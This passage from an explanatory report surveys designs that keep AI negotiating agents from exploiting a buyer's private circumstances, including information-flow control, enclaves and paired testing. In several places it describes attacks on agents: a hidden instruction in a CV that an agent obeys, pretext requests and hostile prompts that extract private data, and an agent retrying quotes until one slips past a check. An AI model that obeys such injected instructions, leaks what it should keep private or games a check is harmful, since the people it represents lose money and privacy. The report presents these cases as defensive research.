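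The simulation included attempts to get information under false pretences, such as asking for part of a social security number as a security check. The models disclosed the requested fact or limit in 2 to 56 percent of these cases. Liu tried several remedies on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of the agent's duties did not significantly change how often it represented its principal faithfully. A program that checked binding steps stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it did not prevent disclosure because it did not read the messages. More elaborate instructions reduced breaches of duty but also cut the share of negotiations ending in a deal from 59 to 26 percent.

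Training works better than any of these. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, had a small model write several replies to the same message from the other side. A second model, playing the opponent, read each reply without access to the user's private details and listed the ones it could work out. A third model scored how useful the reply was (U) and how much it leaked (L), both from 0 to 1, with more serious details counting for more. The reward was:

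R = U − 0.5L

Training then made the higher-scoring replies more likely. Because the formula gives leakage only half the weight of usefulness, a reply that leaks some private details can still outscore one that leaks none. For example, a fully useful reply that leaks half of the private details scores 0.75, while a reply that is two-thirds as useful and leaks nothing scores 0.67.

After this training, leakage fell from 37 to 6 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, from 57 to 13 percent for Marin-8B and from 58 to 19 percent for Qwen3-4B, and all three models became more useful. Without it, the much larger Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11 percent and GPT-5.5 leaked 19 percent. Llama and Qwen kept more than 80 percent of their improvement against an opponent they had not trained with. The improvement did not seem to come from lying, since false or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1 percent of the replies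 checked, at similar rates before and after training.

When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B without the opponent's guesses and scored its replies directly against the list of private details, its leakage was about 23 percentage points higher. Training against an opponent that guesses teaches an agent to avoid hints as well as plain statements, which a buyer needs when the seller can draw inferences. But Huang and colleagues measured leakage one reply at a time, and a long negotiation gives the other side more replies to draw inferences from.

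The seller's agent still needs a restraint even if the buyer's agent is discreet, because the dealer may already have bought data about the buyer or kept notes from an earlier visit. Huang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming a "blind opponent" that knows nothing about the user before the conversation starts. The buyer may also need to reveal something, such as the need for delivery on Sunday, to get the right service. The training also does not protect people who have no agent and write to the dealer themselves.

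## Letting the agent hold the information but not use it in setting terms

An agent may need a fact to do its job even when it is barred from using that fact to set terms. A dealer's system can arrange Sunday delivery only if it learns that the buyer wants the van before Monday. A buyer who uses a wheelchair has to say so to get a van with a ramp. An insurer's agent has to read about a claimant's injury and lost wages to work out what the policy covers, and the same details suggest that the claimant needs money quickly and might accept a low offer. An agent that is allowed to offer discounts but not add surcharges also needs such facts, because it has to find out who could not otherwise afford to buy.

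The designer has to let the facts into the system but keep them from affecting the price. The most dependable way is to set prices outside the language model that reads the buyer's messages. Where that is impractical, software can track the barred facts through the agent and block any quote they may have influenced. Researchers developed this software to stop agents from leaking secrets or obeying instructions that attackers hide in web pages or emails. Using it to control pricing is an adaptation, and the published tests do not cover negotiated prices.

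### Separating the conversation from the pricing

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) split a negotiating program into two parts. One part chose a move, such as propose(price=50), and the other turned it into a sentence. The researchers wanted to control the strategy, which was hard when a single neural network did both jobs. The divided systems completed more tasks than earlier ones, and people who tested them found them more human-like.

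A restraint also has to limit what passes from the conversation to the price. A van dealer could do this in four steps:

1. A chat model reads the buyer's messages and fills in a form with the stock number of the van, the delivery day, the delivery distance and the payment method.
2. Ordinary code checks that each entry has the right type. The day must be one of seven and the distance must be a number. No field accepts free text.
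3. A pricing component looks up the van's age, mileage and market value, adds the published delivery charge and returns a price. It has no access to the conversation.
4. The chat model writes the reply, and code checks that the price in it matches the one the pricing component returned.

The chat model has access to the information about the breakdown and can arrange delivery for Sunday. The pricing component receives only a request to deliver this van 20 miles away on Sunday, and it returns $9,000 plus perhaps $120 for the driver.

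If the chat model could also fill in the field for the van's condition, it could enter "excellent" whenever a buyer sounded desperate. Facts about the goods should therefore come from the dealer's own records, and buyers should confirm their choices before they see a price. The pricing component should use the delivery day only to add the cost of delivery, because the day can indicate that a buyer is stranded.

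Some simulations already have parts of this design. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents that run online shops, a fixed program makes all of a supplier's decisions on price and concessions, and a language model only puts them into words. The program refuses a sale unless the price matches its current quote to within 0.005. Similarly, in *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of bargaining agents, the language model that writes the simulated opponent's messages receives a fixed price and an instruction to repeat it exactly and add no new information. It also receives settings for aggressiveness and politeness, which a dealer could keep the same for every buyer. But the model still receives the whole conversation, so only an instruction stops it from taking a harder tone with a buyer who sounds desperate.

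A pricing program can penalise urgency even if it never sees a message. The supplier in *E-Commerce Bench* holds firmer against an agent that concedes quickly, as a buyer with a job on Monday probably would. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, use a formula without this flaw. It is for freight brokers, who pay carriers to haul loads, and it calculates the broker's offer in round *t* of *T* as follows:

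offer(t) = r_min + (t/T)^(1/β) × (r_target − r_min)

β = 3 / (100s), where s = (r_target − r_min) / r_min

Here r_min is the lowest rate and r_target is the rate the broker is willing to move towards. With r_min at $2,000 and r_target at $2,020, β is 3 and the broker has conceded 79 percent of the range halfway through the negotiation. With r_target at $2,200, β is 0.3 and the broker has conceded only 10 percent by then. The broker settles quickly when there is little to gain and holds out when there is more. The carrier's behaviour does not change this sequence of offers. In simulations, the formula achieved similar savings and agreement rates to a language model that bargained freely.

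Information about the counterparty could still affect the offers through the target. Nguyen and colleagues' pricing model uses market signals such as fuel prices. If a broker's model also used the carrier's finances, the target would reflect them, changing both the range and the pace of the offers.

A fixed sequence of offers also costs impatient people more, which a single fixed price avoids. Suppose the van dealer starts at $9,600 and comes down by $100 a round to $9,000. Everyone gets the same offers, but the stranded buyer may accept the first while a patient buyer waits for the last and pays $600 less.

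If the dealer wants the chat model to offer discounts, a single line of code can enforce the rule against surcharges:

price = min(baseline, price proposed by the model)

If the baseline is $9,000, a proposal of $10,800 is reduced to $9,000 and a proposal of $8,400 is unchanged. This works whatever information the model has, provided the baseline is a price many customers actually pay. The model could still refuse the stranded buyer a discount it would give someone else.

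The split also doesn't stop the chat model from hiding a cheaper van or using the Monday deadline in a sales pitch. The dealer can reduce the first problem by having code list every suitable van and every available discount.

### Tracking barred information through the agent

A fixed formula may be too crude for a contract with dozens of linked terms, where the operator wants a language model to make the trade-offs. *Information-flow control*, an older computer security technique, may help. Software labels each piece of data by its origin, copies the labels to anything derived from it, and checks them before the agent acts. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that adapts the technique to language-model agents.

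The van dealer could start with two labels, *permitted* and *barred*. The stock record is permitted. The buyer's message mentions the breakdown, so the whole message is barred, including the request for Sunday delivery. When the agent combines sources, the result takes the most restrictive of their labels:

label(result) = label(source 1) ⊔ label(source 2) ⊔ …

The symbol ⊔ is called a *join*. A note that combines the van's mileage with the buyer's deadline is barred, and so is any summary of that note.

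The dealer then sets up the agent so that it can send a price only by calling a function, quote_price, and not as ordinary text. Before the call goes through, code outside the model checks the labels on the amount and on everything that led to the decision to quote.

| Data or action | Label | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Van's age, mileage and market value | Permitted | Lets them affect the price |
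| Buyer's message | Barred | Keeps it away from the price |
| Model's note: "urgent, needs van by Sunday" | Barred, because it derives from the message | Keeps it away from the price |
| Delivery day: Sunday | Barred, then released for delivery only | Books the driver and adds $120 |
| Quote of $9,000 based on the stock record | Permitted | Sends it |
| Quote of $10,800 from a model that read the message | Barred | Blocks it |

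The FIDES rule on untrusted data is a better model here than an ordinary secrecy rule, which would be useless because the buyer already knows about the breakdown and loses nothing if the agent mentions it. The FIDES rule lets the agent take a consequential action only if all the data that influenced the decision came from trusted sources. The dealer can treat the buyer's circumstances as untrusted for pricing and trusted for delivery.

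FIDES can also hide restricted data from the main model by storing the data in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model could then pass the buyer's message to a delivery tool without reading it. If the main model needs a detail from the message, a second model with no access to tools reads the variable and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no.

Releasing the delivery day in the table is an example of *declassification*, a deliberate decision to let a labelled value through for a particular purpose. A pricing rule has to consider what the released value means and where it will go, as well as its size. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might release a yes-or-no answer because one bit is too small to carry an attacker's instructions. That reasoning does not work for prices, because the yes-or-no answer to "Is the buyer stranded?" is worth $1,800 to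 the dealer.

### How later systems extend the idea

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published shortly before FIDES, fixes the agent's plan before the agent sees any outside data. Girrens and Wang (2026) describe how it works in *SPA*. One model turns the user's request into a program, and a second model reads outside material but cannot change the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy on which values it accepts. For the van, the program might look up the price, send it and arrange delivery, whatever the buyer wrote.

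CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python's flexible data types and error handling still make it hard to guarantee where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language designed for security.

SPA, Girrens and Wang's own system, uses such a language. It has only six kinds of step, and a checker examines the complete plan before any step runs. It can therefore catch a plan like this one:

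if buyer_stranded: quote_price(10800), otherwise: quote_price(9000)

Neither number comes from the buyer's message, so a system that looked only for copied data would find nothing wrong. SPA also gives each step the label of the condition that decides whether it runs:

label(step) = label(condition) ⊔ label(inputs)

SPA would reject the plan because the condition is barred. Even the $9,000 quote is barred, since the system sends it only after finding that the buyer is not stranded.

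*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which protects private records from outsiders who try to trick an agent into revealing them. Code outside the model intercepts every message the agent tries to send and every document it tries to share. If protected records may have affected the text and the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares the text with the records and answers SAFE or BLOCKED. In one attack, the outsider disguised a request for private facts as joint work on a shared document. Agents with only a strict set of privacy instructions leaked 52.2 percent of the sensitive items, while agents with FlowSeal leaked 0.5 percent.

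A dealer could put the same interceptor in front of quote_price, but the comparison step would not work well there, because the number 10,800 does not resemble a breakdown in the way a sentence about an illness resembles the medical record it came from. To judge the number, the checker would have to work out what the van should cost using only the permitted facts, and the dealer could then charge that amount instead.

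These systems also assume an honest operator. Girrens and Wang treat the labels and policies as trusted because the deployer, who sets them, is the party they want to protect. A dealer that marks "starts a job on Monday" as permitted information can earn an extra $1,800 from the buyer, because the software enforces the policy even when it is faulty.

### Influence without copying

The hardest case is an agent that has read about the breakdown and then haggles freely. Suppose it usually lowers its price from $9,600 to $9,300 and then to $9,000. With the stranded buyer, it drops only to $9,550 and then to $9,500, and sounds less willing to go lower, so the buyer accepts. Every offer was within the normal range, and none mentioned the breakdown. SPA's checker would find no condition to label, because the decision happened inside the language model.

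*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *implicit control influence* for cases where a piece of information changes whether the agent takes an action, or the details of that action, but none of the information's content appears in the action. The definition compares what the agent did with what it would have done if neutral content had replaced the information.

The NeuroTaint system audits an agent's records after a run. It first looks for copied or paraphrased content. If it finds none, it uses another model to assess whether the agent would have done the same thing if a placeholder such as "No relevant information found" had replaced the suspect source. In the van example, that model would assess whether the agent would still have settled at $9,500 if the buyer had not mentioned the breakdown.

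Cai and colleagues compared NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES on 400 scenarios. In half of them, untrusted information actually reached or influenced a sensitive action.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit influences found, out of 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flows of all kinds found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 clean scenarios | 16 | 106 |

The comparison probably makes FIDES look worse than it is. Cai and colleagues designed the scenarios around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for, while FIDES is meant to block actions as they happen. Their version of FIDES also raised no alarms on four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses.

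NeuroTaint's false alarms would be a problem in a sales conversation. Fourteen of the 16 came from scenarios in which the source and the action merely shared a topic, and it got every scenario of that type wrong. A buyer's messages and a dealer's replies are all about vans. If the dealer audited only the price, there would be no text to match, and the result would depend entirely on the second model's prediction. Running the agent several more times without the breakdown would give better evidence.

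The audit averages about a quarter of a second per run, so a dealer might be able to finish it before sending a quote. Cai and colleagues used it only afterwards, when the dealer's remedy would be a refund.

Another approach is to measure the information's influence inside the model. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) makes small changes to the numbers that represent a passage in the model and calculates, in bits, how much the probabilities of the model's next words shift. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the method does not underestimate the effect of such small changes. In its main example, which is close to a pricing decision, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. The hidden instruction contributed 82 bits to the recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's real criteria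 and 16 from the neutral text.

A dealer could measure the sentence about the breakdown in the same way, but even neutral text scored 16 bits, so someone would have to decide how much influence is too much. The method also describes small changes around one message and does not predict what the agent would have charged without it. Štorek and colleagues found that a much smaller model can stand in for one whose internals are inaccessible, but that may not hold for a sales agent trained on profit, since the smaller model would not have learned the same behaviour.

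The agent's own explanation of a price is poor evidence of whether it used the information. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to record what agents do, distinguishes the evidence that supports a decision from the information that influenced it. The van's low mileage may support a price of $9,500 even if the agent stopped conceding because of the breakdown.

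Private information can harmfully influence an agent without producing an action to inspect. In another of Shim and colleagues' attacks, an outsider gave the agent a list of true and false private facts and asked it to delete the errors. The agent wrote nothing sensitive, but the entries it left revealed which facts were true. A sales agent could similarly exploit the stranded buyer by never mentioning a discount, and a check that runs only when the agent quotes a price would miss this.

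### Over-blocking and missed influence

Strict labelling would catch the slow concessions, but it would also block almost everything else. Any word that a language model reads may slightly affect any word it later writes, so once the agent has read about the breakdown, strict labelling bars all its quotes, including an ordinary one of $9,000. Štorek and colleagues conclude that non-interference, which requires that the barred fact have no effect, is too strong a target for these agents. Costa and colleagues also stop short of non-interference. Their system, FIDES, controls direct flows of data but does not fully prevent information from affecting which steps the agent takes.

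In tests on ordinary office, travel and banking tasks, strict checks sharply reduced the number of tasks agents completed. When Costa and colleagues added the checks to a simple agent, the share of banking tasks it completed fell from 98.8 to 37.5 percent. FIDES, which hides restricted data instead of letting it taint the whole conversation, completed 52.5 percent with the same checks. In SPA, fixing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so adding the checks reduced successful attacks only from 0.4 percent to zero, while completed tasks fell from 53 to 29 percent.

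A better model can recover some of this loss. FIDES completed 68 percent of travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41 percent with GPT-4o. But most of SPA's failures occurred because the task required the agent to act on untrusted data, and a better model cannot change that requirement.

Shim and colleagues measured both kinds of error by replacing FlowSeal's checker with one that gave the same answer every time.

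| Checker's answer for unknown recipients | Sensitive items leaked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on the content | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |

The balance between correct and false alarms also depends on how common the problem is. Suppose a dealer's agent makes 1,000 quotes and a buyer's desperation influences 100 of them. At the error rates in Cai and colleagues' test, NeuroTaint would catch about 93 of the 100 and wrongly flag 72 of the other 900. FIDES would catch about 43 and wrongly flag 477. Even with NeuroTaint, over 40 percent of the alarms would be false, though the error rates in real sales could be quite different.

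False alarms matter less for a price than for most other actions, because the dealer can usually offer a standard price instead. An office agent fails at its task if it cannot make a payment, but a sales agent whose quote is blocked can send the standard $9,000 price, and the buyer still gets the van. False alarms mainly hurt buyers who would have received a discount. A dealer can therefore use a stricter check than the office tests suggest, at least for goods with a known market price. A custom supply contract may have no standard price, so a person might have to review each blocked offer.

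The agent should not get a second attempt after a blocked quote. SPA ends the task when a plan fails, because a planner that could keep revising might find an unsafe plan that passes. FlowSeal lets the agent rewrite a blocked message, which is reasonable when the aim is to remove a private detail. But an agent that could retry a price might keep lowering it from $10,800 until the check failed to catch a quote that still used the information.

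## Negotiating inside a sealed or neutral system

If both sides put their private information into a system that neither controls, and it releases only the agreed terms, the van dealer never learns about the breakdown that put the buyer in a hurry, and so cannot use that information in a later deal or sell it to anyone else. But the buyer may still pay $10,800, because the seller's agent inside the system has access to information about the breakdown. Preventing this requires building a pricing rule into the system, and some rules that sound fair still charge the stranded buyer more.

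### How an NDAI agreement works

The most fully worked-out design addresses a different problem. An investor won't pay for an idea until the inventor explains it, but can then use it without paying. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids this, but breaches are hard to detect and prove. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each side send an AI agent to negotiate inside a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), or enclave, a hardware-isolated area where the machine's owner can't see or alter the running code.

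In the model, the idea is worth ω to the investor, and the inventor reveals a part of it worth ω̂. Working alone, the inventor could earn a fraction α₀ of the value of whatever remains secret. P is the price.

| | Inventor receives | Investor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Investor pays | P + α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ − P |
| Investor takes the idea without paying | α₀(ω − ω̂) | ω̂ |

Once the inventor has revealed anything, the investor saves P by not paying. An inventor who expects this reveals nothing and earns α₀ω alone. If the idea is worth $1 million and α₀ is 0.4, the inventor earns $400,000 and the investor gets nothing.

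The enclave makes it impossible to take the idea without paying, so the inventor can safely reveal all of it. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents then divide the extra value equally, which gives a price of:

P = θω, where θ = (1 + α₀) / 2

Here θ is 0.7, so the investor pays $700,000, and each side is $300,000 better off than without a deal. The negotiation has four steps:

1. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives the other agent the idea.
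2. Inside the enclave, the inventor's agent shows the idea to the investor's agent, which assesses its value.
3. The investor's agent makes an offer or leaves, and the inventor's agent accepts or leaves.
4. If both accept, the program releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes everything.

The result holds only if breaking into the enclave costs more than the secret is worth. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among five enclave providers so that any three would have to collude to read it. They assume a 4.4 percent chance of detection and a penalty C for each provider caught. Collusion does not pay as long as:

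(1 − 0.044) × ω/3 ≤ 0.044 × C

They put C at $7.5 billion, assuming that a detected breach would destroy a provider's whole enclave business. This gives a limit of about $1 billion, though they call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc". Nobody would organise such a conspiracy to overcharge one van buyer, but a marketplace that held millions of buyers' price limits would be a more attractive target.

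The agents do not have to be perfect. In one example, the inventor's share is 60 percent and the investor's agent makes random errors in its offers. The inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low, so half the deals fail. The investor still gains on average until the errors reach 40 percent of the value of the best possible idea, or 60 percent if a budget caps what the agent can spend.

### What an agent inside can still exploit

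Even in this ideal model, desperation costs the inventor money. Suppose the inventor has run out of savings and, working alone, could earn only a tenth of the idea's value. Then α₀ is 0.1, θ falls to 0.55, and the price of the same idea drops from $700,000 to $550,000.

The program does not guarantee even an equal split. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) gives it as a few lines of code that run the negotiation and return the contract if there is a deal, or nothing if there is not. No line checks the price, so an investor's agent that discovered the inventor's lack of savings could offer $110,000, and the program would release that contract too.

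The investor could also use the budget to force a low price. If α₀ is 0.4 and the investor's agent has only $450,000 to spend, the inventor does better by accepting than by working alone. Stephenson and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest that both sides could inspect the budget beforehand, or the inventor could respond by revealing less of the idea.

The same design could make things worse for the van buyer. A buyer's agent that would normally keep the $11,000 limit secret might reveal it because the enclave is set up to delete the conversation. The seller's agent could then ask for $10,800. The dealer would receive a signed contract and never hear about the breakdown, but the buyer would still pay an extra $1,800.

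Deletion stops the dealer from reusing what its agent learned, but it does not always help buyers. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a shop that meets the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay per day is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. A shop that remembers the customer charges 0.3 on the first day. On the second day, it charges 0.6 if the customer bought on the first day and 0.3 if not. A shop that can prove it forgets charges 0.5 each day.

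The forgetful shop earns an average of 0.5 over the two days, compared with 0.45 for the shop that remembers, so it has a reason to install the technology. But at these prices, customers' average gain falls from 0.325 to 0.25, because the shop no longer needs a low first price to attract customers who are wary of revealing what they would pay. The example assumes that customers know when a shop remembers them and plan ahead. A customer who did not know would have more to gain from deletion.

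### Whether agents recognise a secure system

An agent cannot see what hardware it is running on, so it has to rely on its instructions or on *remote attestation*, a signed statement from the hardware identifying the code that is running. Bottazzi and Park tested how ten models responded to such evidence. Each model acted for an inventor and answered a buyer's request for technical details, and another model scored how much it disclosed, from 0 to 1. The experiment covered ten inventions and about 2,000 replies.

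| What the researchers told the agent | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It is in an enclave | 0.445 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation check passes | 0.468 |
| It is in an enclave, but the attestation check fails | 0.091 |

A failed check reduced disclosure in every model, but a passed check had no consistent effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure score rose from 0.24 to 0.64 when the check passed, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.75 to 0.22. GPT-5.2 disclosed nearly everything based on the claim alone, and still scored 0.44 when the check failed.

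An unproven claim that the system is sealed is the greater danger for the van buyer. All ten models disclosed more on average when given this claim, though some only slightly more. A dishonest dealer could tell the buyer's agent that it was in a sealed system and then read everything the agent said. The buyer's side can avoid this by having ordinary code check the attestation before giving the agent the $11,000 limit.

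The experiment used no real enclave, and each agent wrote only one reply. An agent might hold back details in its first message as a bargaining tactic, even if it trusted the system completely. But an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy also suggests that agents make poor use of secrecy. Bottazzi and Park expected players with access to sealed negotiations to form more alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones.

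### Putting a neutral AI in the middle

A single model could replace the two opposing agents. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the parties agree in advance on the model, its prompt, the inputs it accepts and the outputs it may produce. The model keeps no memory of what it reads. For the van, it could read both sides' messages and return only a price and a delivery day, or "no deal".

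This suits the van buyer better than an NDAI agreement, because no agent inside the system is working for the dealer and the buyer can read the pricing rule in advance. But the protection is weaker than a cryptographic proof because it depends on how the model behaves. When the researchers asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a graph-colouring puzzle, it was right only 35 percent of the time, though it was better at writing code for the check. Current models are far more capable, but there is still no reason to have a language model calculate a price when one line of code can do it.

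*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes such a system, built with real enclave hardware and three small language models. The enclave alone did not protect secrets, because anyone allowed to query the model could extract them with hostile prompts. These prompts extracted protected details word for word in 49 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the model and task. With extra training and an output filter, leakage was at most 5 percent in every test.

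In a question-answering task, a model took 2 to 3 seconds to reply, the filter added about 9 seconds, and rewriting a reply that failed the check took another 29 seconds. These delays are tolerable for a van sale and much shorter than those of the cryptographic alternatives, some of which take about five minutes per word fragment. Duddu and He did not test bargaining, and their filter, like FlowSeal's, would probably miss a price of $10,800.

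The legal scholars Pelled and Naftali Ben-Zion (2026), in *Redesigning Disclosure Norms for AI-Mediated Commercial Negotiations*, would give a neutral AI a larger role. Negotiators often hide facts that would improve the contract, because revealing them would weaken their position. Pelled and Naftali Ben-Zion propose an intermediary that takes in both sides' private information and designs the terms. Pelled's research summary, *Contracts and Disclosure*, calls this "AI escrow". It has three levels of revelation, to which the van sale might apply as follows:

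| Level | Who learns the information | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| AI-exclusive | Only the intermediary, which uses it to design the contract | The buyer's Monday deadline |
| Contingent | The other side, but only once there is a contract | The buyer's home address |
| Traditional | The other side, before it agrees | A fault in the van's gearbox |

The last level is necessary because a buyer cannot sensibly agree to a price without knowing about the gearbox. The contingent level works like an NDAI agreement, because neither side can leave with the other's information. Pelled and Naftali Ben-Zion argue that the law should encourage parties to use such intermediaries instead of requiring them to disclose everything to each other in advance.

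The intermediary could find the better contracts that Cosentino and colleagues' informed agents reached, without telling either side what the other wanted.

But the proposal's aim is to maximise the parties' joint gain, which is the same at any price both would accept. An intermediary with no other instruction would have no basis for choosing $9,000 over $10,800.

### Negotiating on the parties' own devices

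The parties can also avoid a shared system by keeping their secrets on their own phones or computers. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (Roy and Singh, 2026) describes a system for insurance and business purchasing in which small models on each side's device negotiate.

Before bargaining, the devices use encryption that allows calculation on hidden numbers to find out whether the two sides' acceptable ranges overlap. Neither learns anything except yes or no. Each offer then comes with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. In this case, it proves that the offer is within the sender's own range. Each agent runs inside an enclave and exchanges attestations with the other. When the two offers are nearly equal, the agents settle on the midpoint:

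p* = (offer A + offer B) / 2

In simulated negotiations, 87 percent ended in an acceptable deal, after an average of about six rounds.

None of these checks would protect the stranded buyer. If the dealer's agent holds out until the offers are $10,790 and $10,810, the agreed price is $10,800. The buyer's offer is below $11,000 and the dealer's is above $8,000, so both proofs are valid. The formula does not split the gain between those two limits. It takes the midpoint of the last two offers, which are almost equal by then because haggling has already largely set the price.

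A dealer could also misuse the overlap check by entering a false minimum. If the dealer enters $10,000 and the answer is yes, the buyer's limit is at least $10,000. If the dealer starts with a range of $8,000 to $12,000, five such checks would narrow the limit to within $125. The system would have to restrict how often a dealer could restart with the same buyer.

Roy and Singh acknowledge other weaknesses. An observer can infer an agent's limit from how quickly it replies and how its concessions shrink, as in Rani's simulations. The reported 94 percent reduction in exposed data compared with a cloud system does not account for such inferences. An opponent could exploit a predictable agent with delays or extreme offers, and parties could collude outside the system and use the system to create a respectable record. The small models also struggle with complicated deals, so the system sends some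 of the harder reasoning to the cloud, although it is meant to keep financial data on the device.

### Choosing how to divide the gain

Suppose the dealer and buyer use a perfectly secure system and report their true limits, and the dealer's limit is $8,000. The table compares free bargaining, in which the dealer's agent learns the buyer's limit, with two rules that the program could enforce.

| Buyer | Limit | Free bargaining | Equal split | Posted price of $9,000 |
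|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an ordinary week | $9,600 | Up to $9,600 | $8,800 | $9,000 |
| Stranded | $11,000 | Up to $11,000 | $9,500 | $9,000 |
| Short of money | $8,500 | Up to $8,500 | $8,250 | No sale |

The equal split still charges the stranded buyer $700 extra, but the dealer could make the same profit without this surcharge. If one buyer in ten is stranded and the rest are in an ordinary week, the average price under an equal split is $8,870. If the dealer charged everyone that price, the stranded buyer would pay $630 less and each of the others $70 more.

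An equal split also reveals the limits that the system is supposed to keep secret. If a dealer's limit is $8,000 and the system sets a price of $9,500, the dealer can calculate the buyer's limit as 2 × $9,500 − $8,000 = $11,000. Deleting the conversation does not prevent this. A sale at a posted price of $9,000 reveals only that the buyer would pay at least $9,000.

The parties would also have a reason to lie. A stranded buyer who reported a limit of $9,000 would pay only $8,500. A dealer that had already learned about the breakdown from purchased data could report a minimum of $10,600, and the program would split the difference at $10,800.

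A posted price removes the reason to lie. *(Almost) Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (2016) defines it as a price that does not depend on what either party thinks the goods are worth, with a sale only if both accept. According to *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026), Hagerty and Rogerson proved in 1987 that posted prices are the only rules under which each side always does best by being honest, neither side ever loses by taking part, and no outsider has to contribute money. If a buyer's report could change the price of a sale, the buyer would report whatever number made it lowest, and a seller would likewise report whatever number made it highest, so the price cannot depend on either report.

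The drawback is that the sale to the buyer who is short of money falls through. No rule avoids this kind of loss entirely. *On the Optimal Fixed-Price Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (2023) cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof that, in general, a system cannot at once give both sides a reason to be honest, avoid running a deficit and complete every worthwhile sale.

For the van, the program could combine the two rules by splitting the gain equally but never charging more than $9,000:

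price = min($9,000, midpoint of the two limits)

The ordinary buyer would pay $8,800, the stranded buyer $9,000 and the buyer who is short of money $8,250. Both sides would again have a reason to misreport their limits, but no report could push the price above $9,000. Because the restraint is meant to protect desperate buyers, that ceiling is probably worth the incentive to misreport.

Someone has to set the $9,000 price, perhaps from a published valuation, before any information about the buyer enters the system. If the dealer's agent could set the price after reading about the breakdown, it would post $10,800. A marketplace could still make money by running the system. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* reports a result by Loertscher and Niedermayer that an intermediary can do as well as possible for itself by charging a fee on the seller's posted price.

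An invention has no market price to post, and its value is unclear until the investor's agent has examined it. But the program could fix the inventor's share in advance. If every inventor received 70 percent of the assessed value, the inventor with no savings would get $700,000 for the $1 million idea, the same as anyone else. Inventors who could earn more than 70 percent alone would refuse, a loss like the missed van sale. The assessment would also need protection, since an investor's agent could undervalue the idea to reduce the payment.

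The parties have to agree on such a rule before the negotiation, because there may be nothing to inspect afterwards. Bottazzi and Park point out that outsiders cannot see what an agent says inside a working enclave of this kind. If the program releases only the contract, the buyer has no record of whether the seller's agent used the breakdown to reach $10,800.

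## Testing whether the restraint works

The most direct way to check a restraint is a *paired test*. The tester runs the agent on two buyers who differ only in a barred fact and compares the terms it offers them. If a van dealer's agent quotes $9,000 both to a buyer whose van has broken down and to an otherwise identical buyer whose van still runs, the restraint held in that case. A convincing test needs hundreds of pairs, because agents' replies vary from run to run, and separate checks for proxies, memory and facts that come up late. An outsider who sees only conversations or prices can learn much less.

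### Writing the matched cases

For each barred fact, the tester writes two versions of a buyer's message. One version states the fact, and the control should state its opposite, because deleting the sentence would also shorten the message. "My van died on Tuesday and I start a job on Monday" could become "My van still runs and I can wait for the right one". The van for sale, the date, the dealer's records and the agent's instructions stay the same. Software can confirm this, as in Liu's benchmark, where an automatic check ensures that the agent's prompt is byte-for-byte identical across all seven versions of a situation.

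If the agent would learn a fact about the other party from a customer file, the tester varies the file. Miceli-Barone and colleagues similarly changed one clause of the agent's instructions to reveal or withhold the other side's limit.

Changing one sentence can alter more than the tester intended, as when a message about a breakdown also sounds more hurried. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the paired test for hiring, loan and university admission decisions. One language model proposed facts that might sway a decision, and another checked whether the matched versions differed in anything else. The check removed 42 percent of the proposed facts. Its ratings were within one point of human ratings 80 percent of the time, so a person should still read a sample of the pairs.

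Longer conversations are harder to match. A language model playing the buyer may answer differently after the first reply, making the two conversations diverge. A buyer that follows fixed rules avoids this. It also keeps the buyer's patience constant, so any difference in price must come from the seller's agent and not from a stranded buyer giving in sooner.

Liu replayed scenarios against a scripted counterparty, adding to a language model's first message a sentence that revealed its principal's limit. In pairs where both runs reached a deal and the agent had not revealed the limit by itself, the principal lost 0.30 to 0.32 of the available gain. Over all pairs, the loss was only 0.12 to 0.21, because the agent had already revealed the limit in up to 42 percent of the unaltered runs. A van test would understate the problem in the same way if some control buyers also hinted at an emergency.

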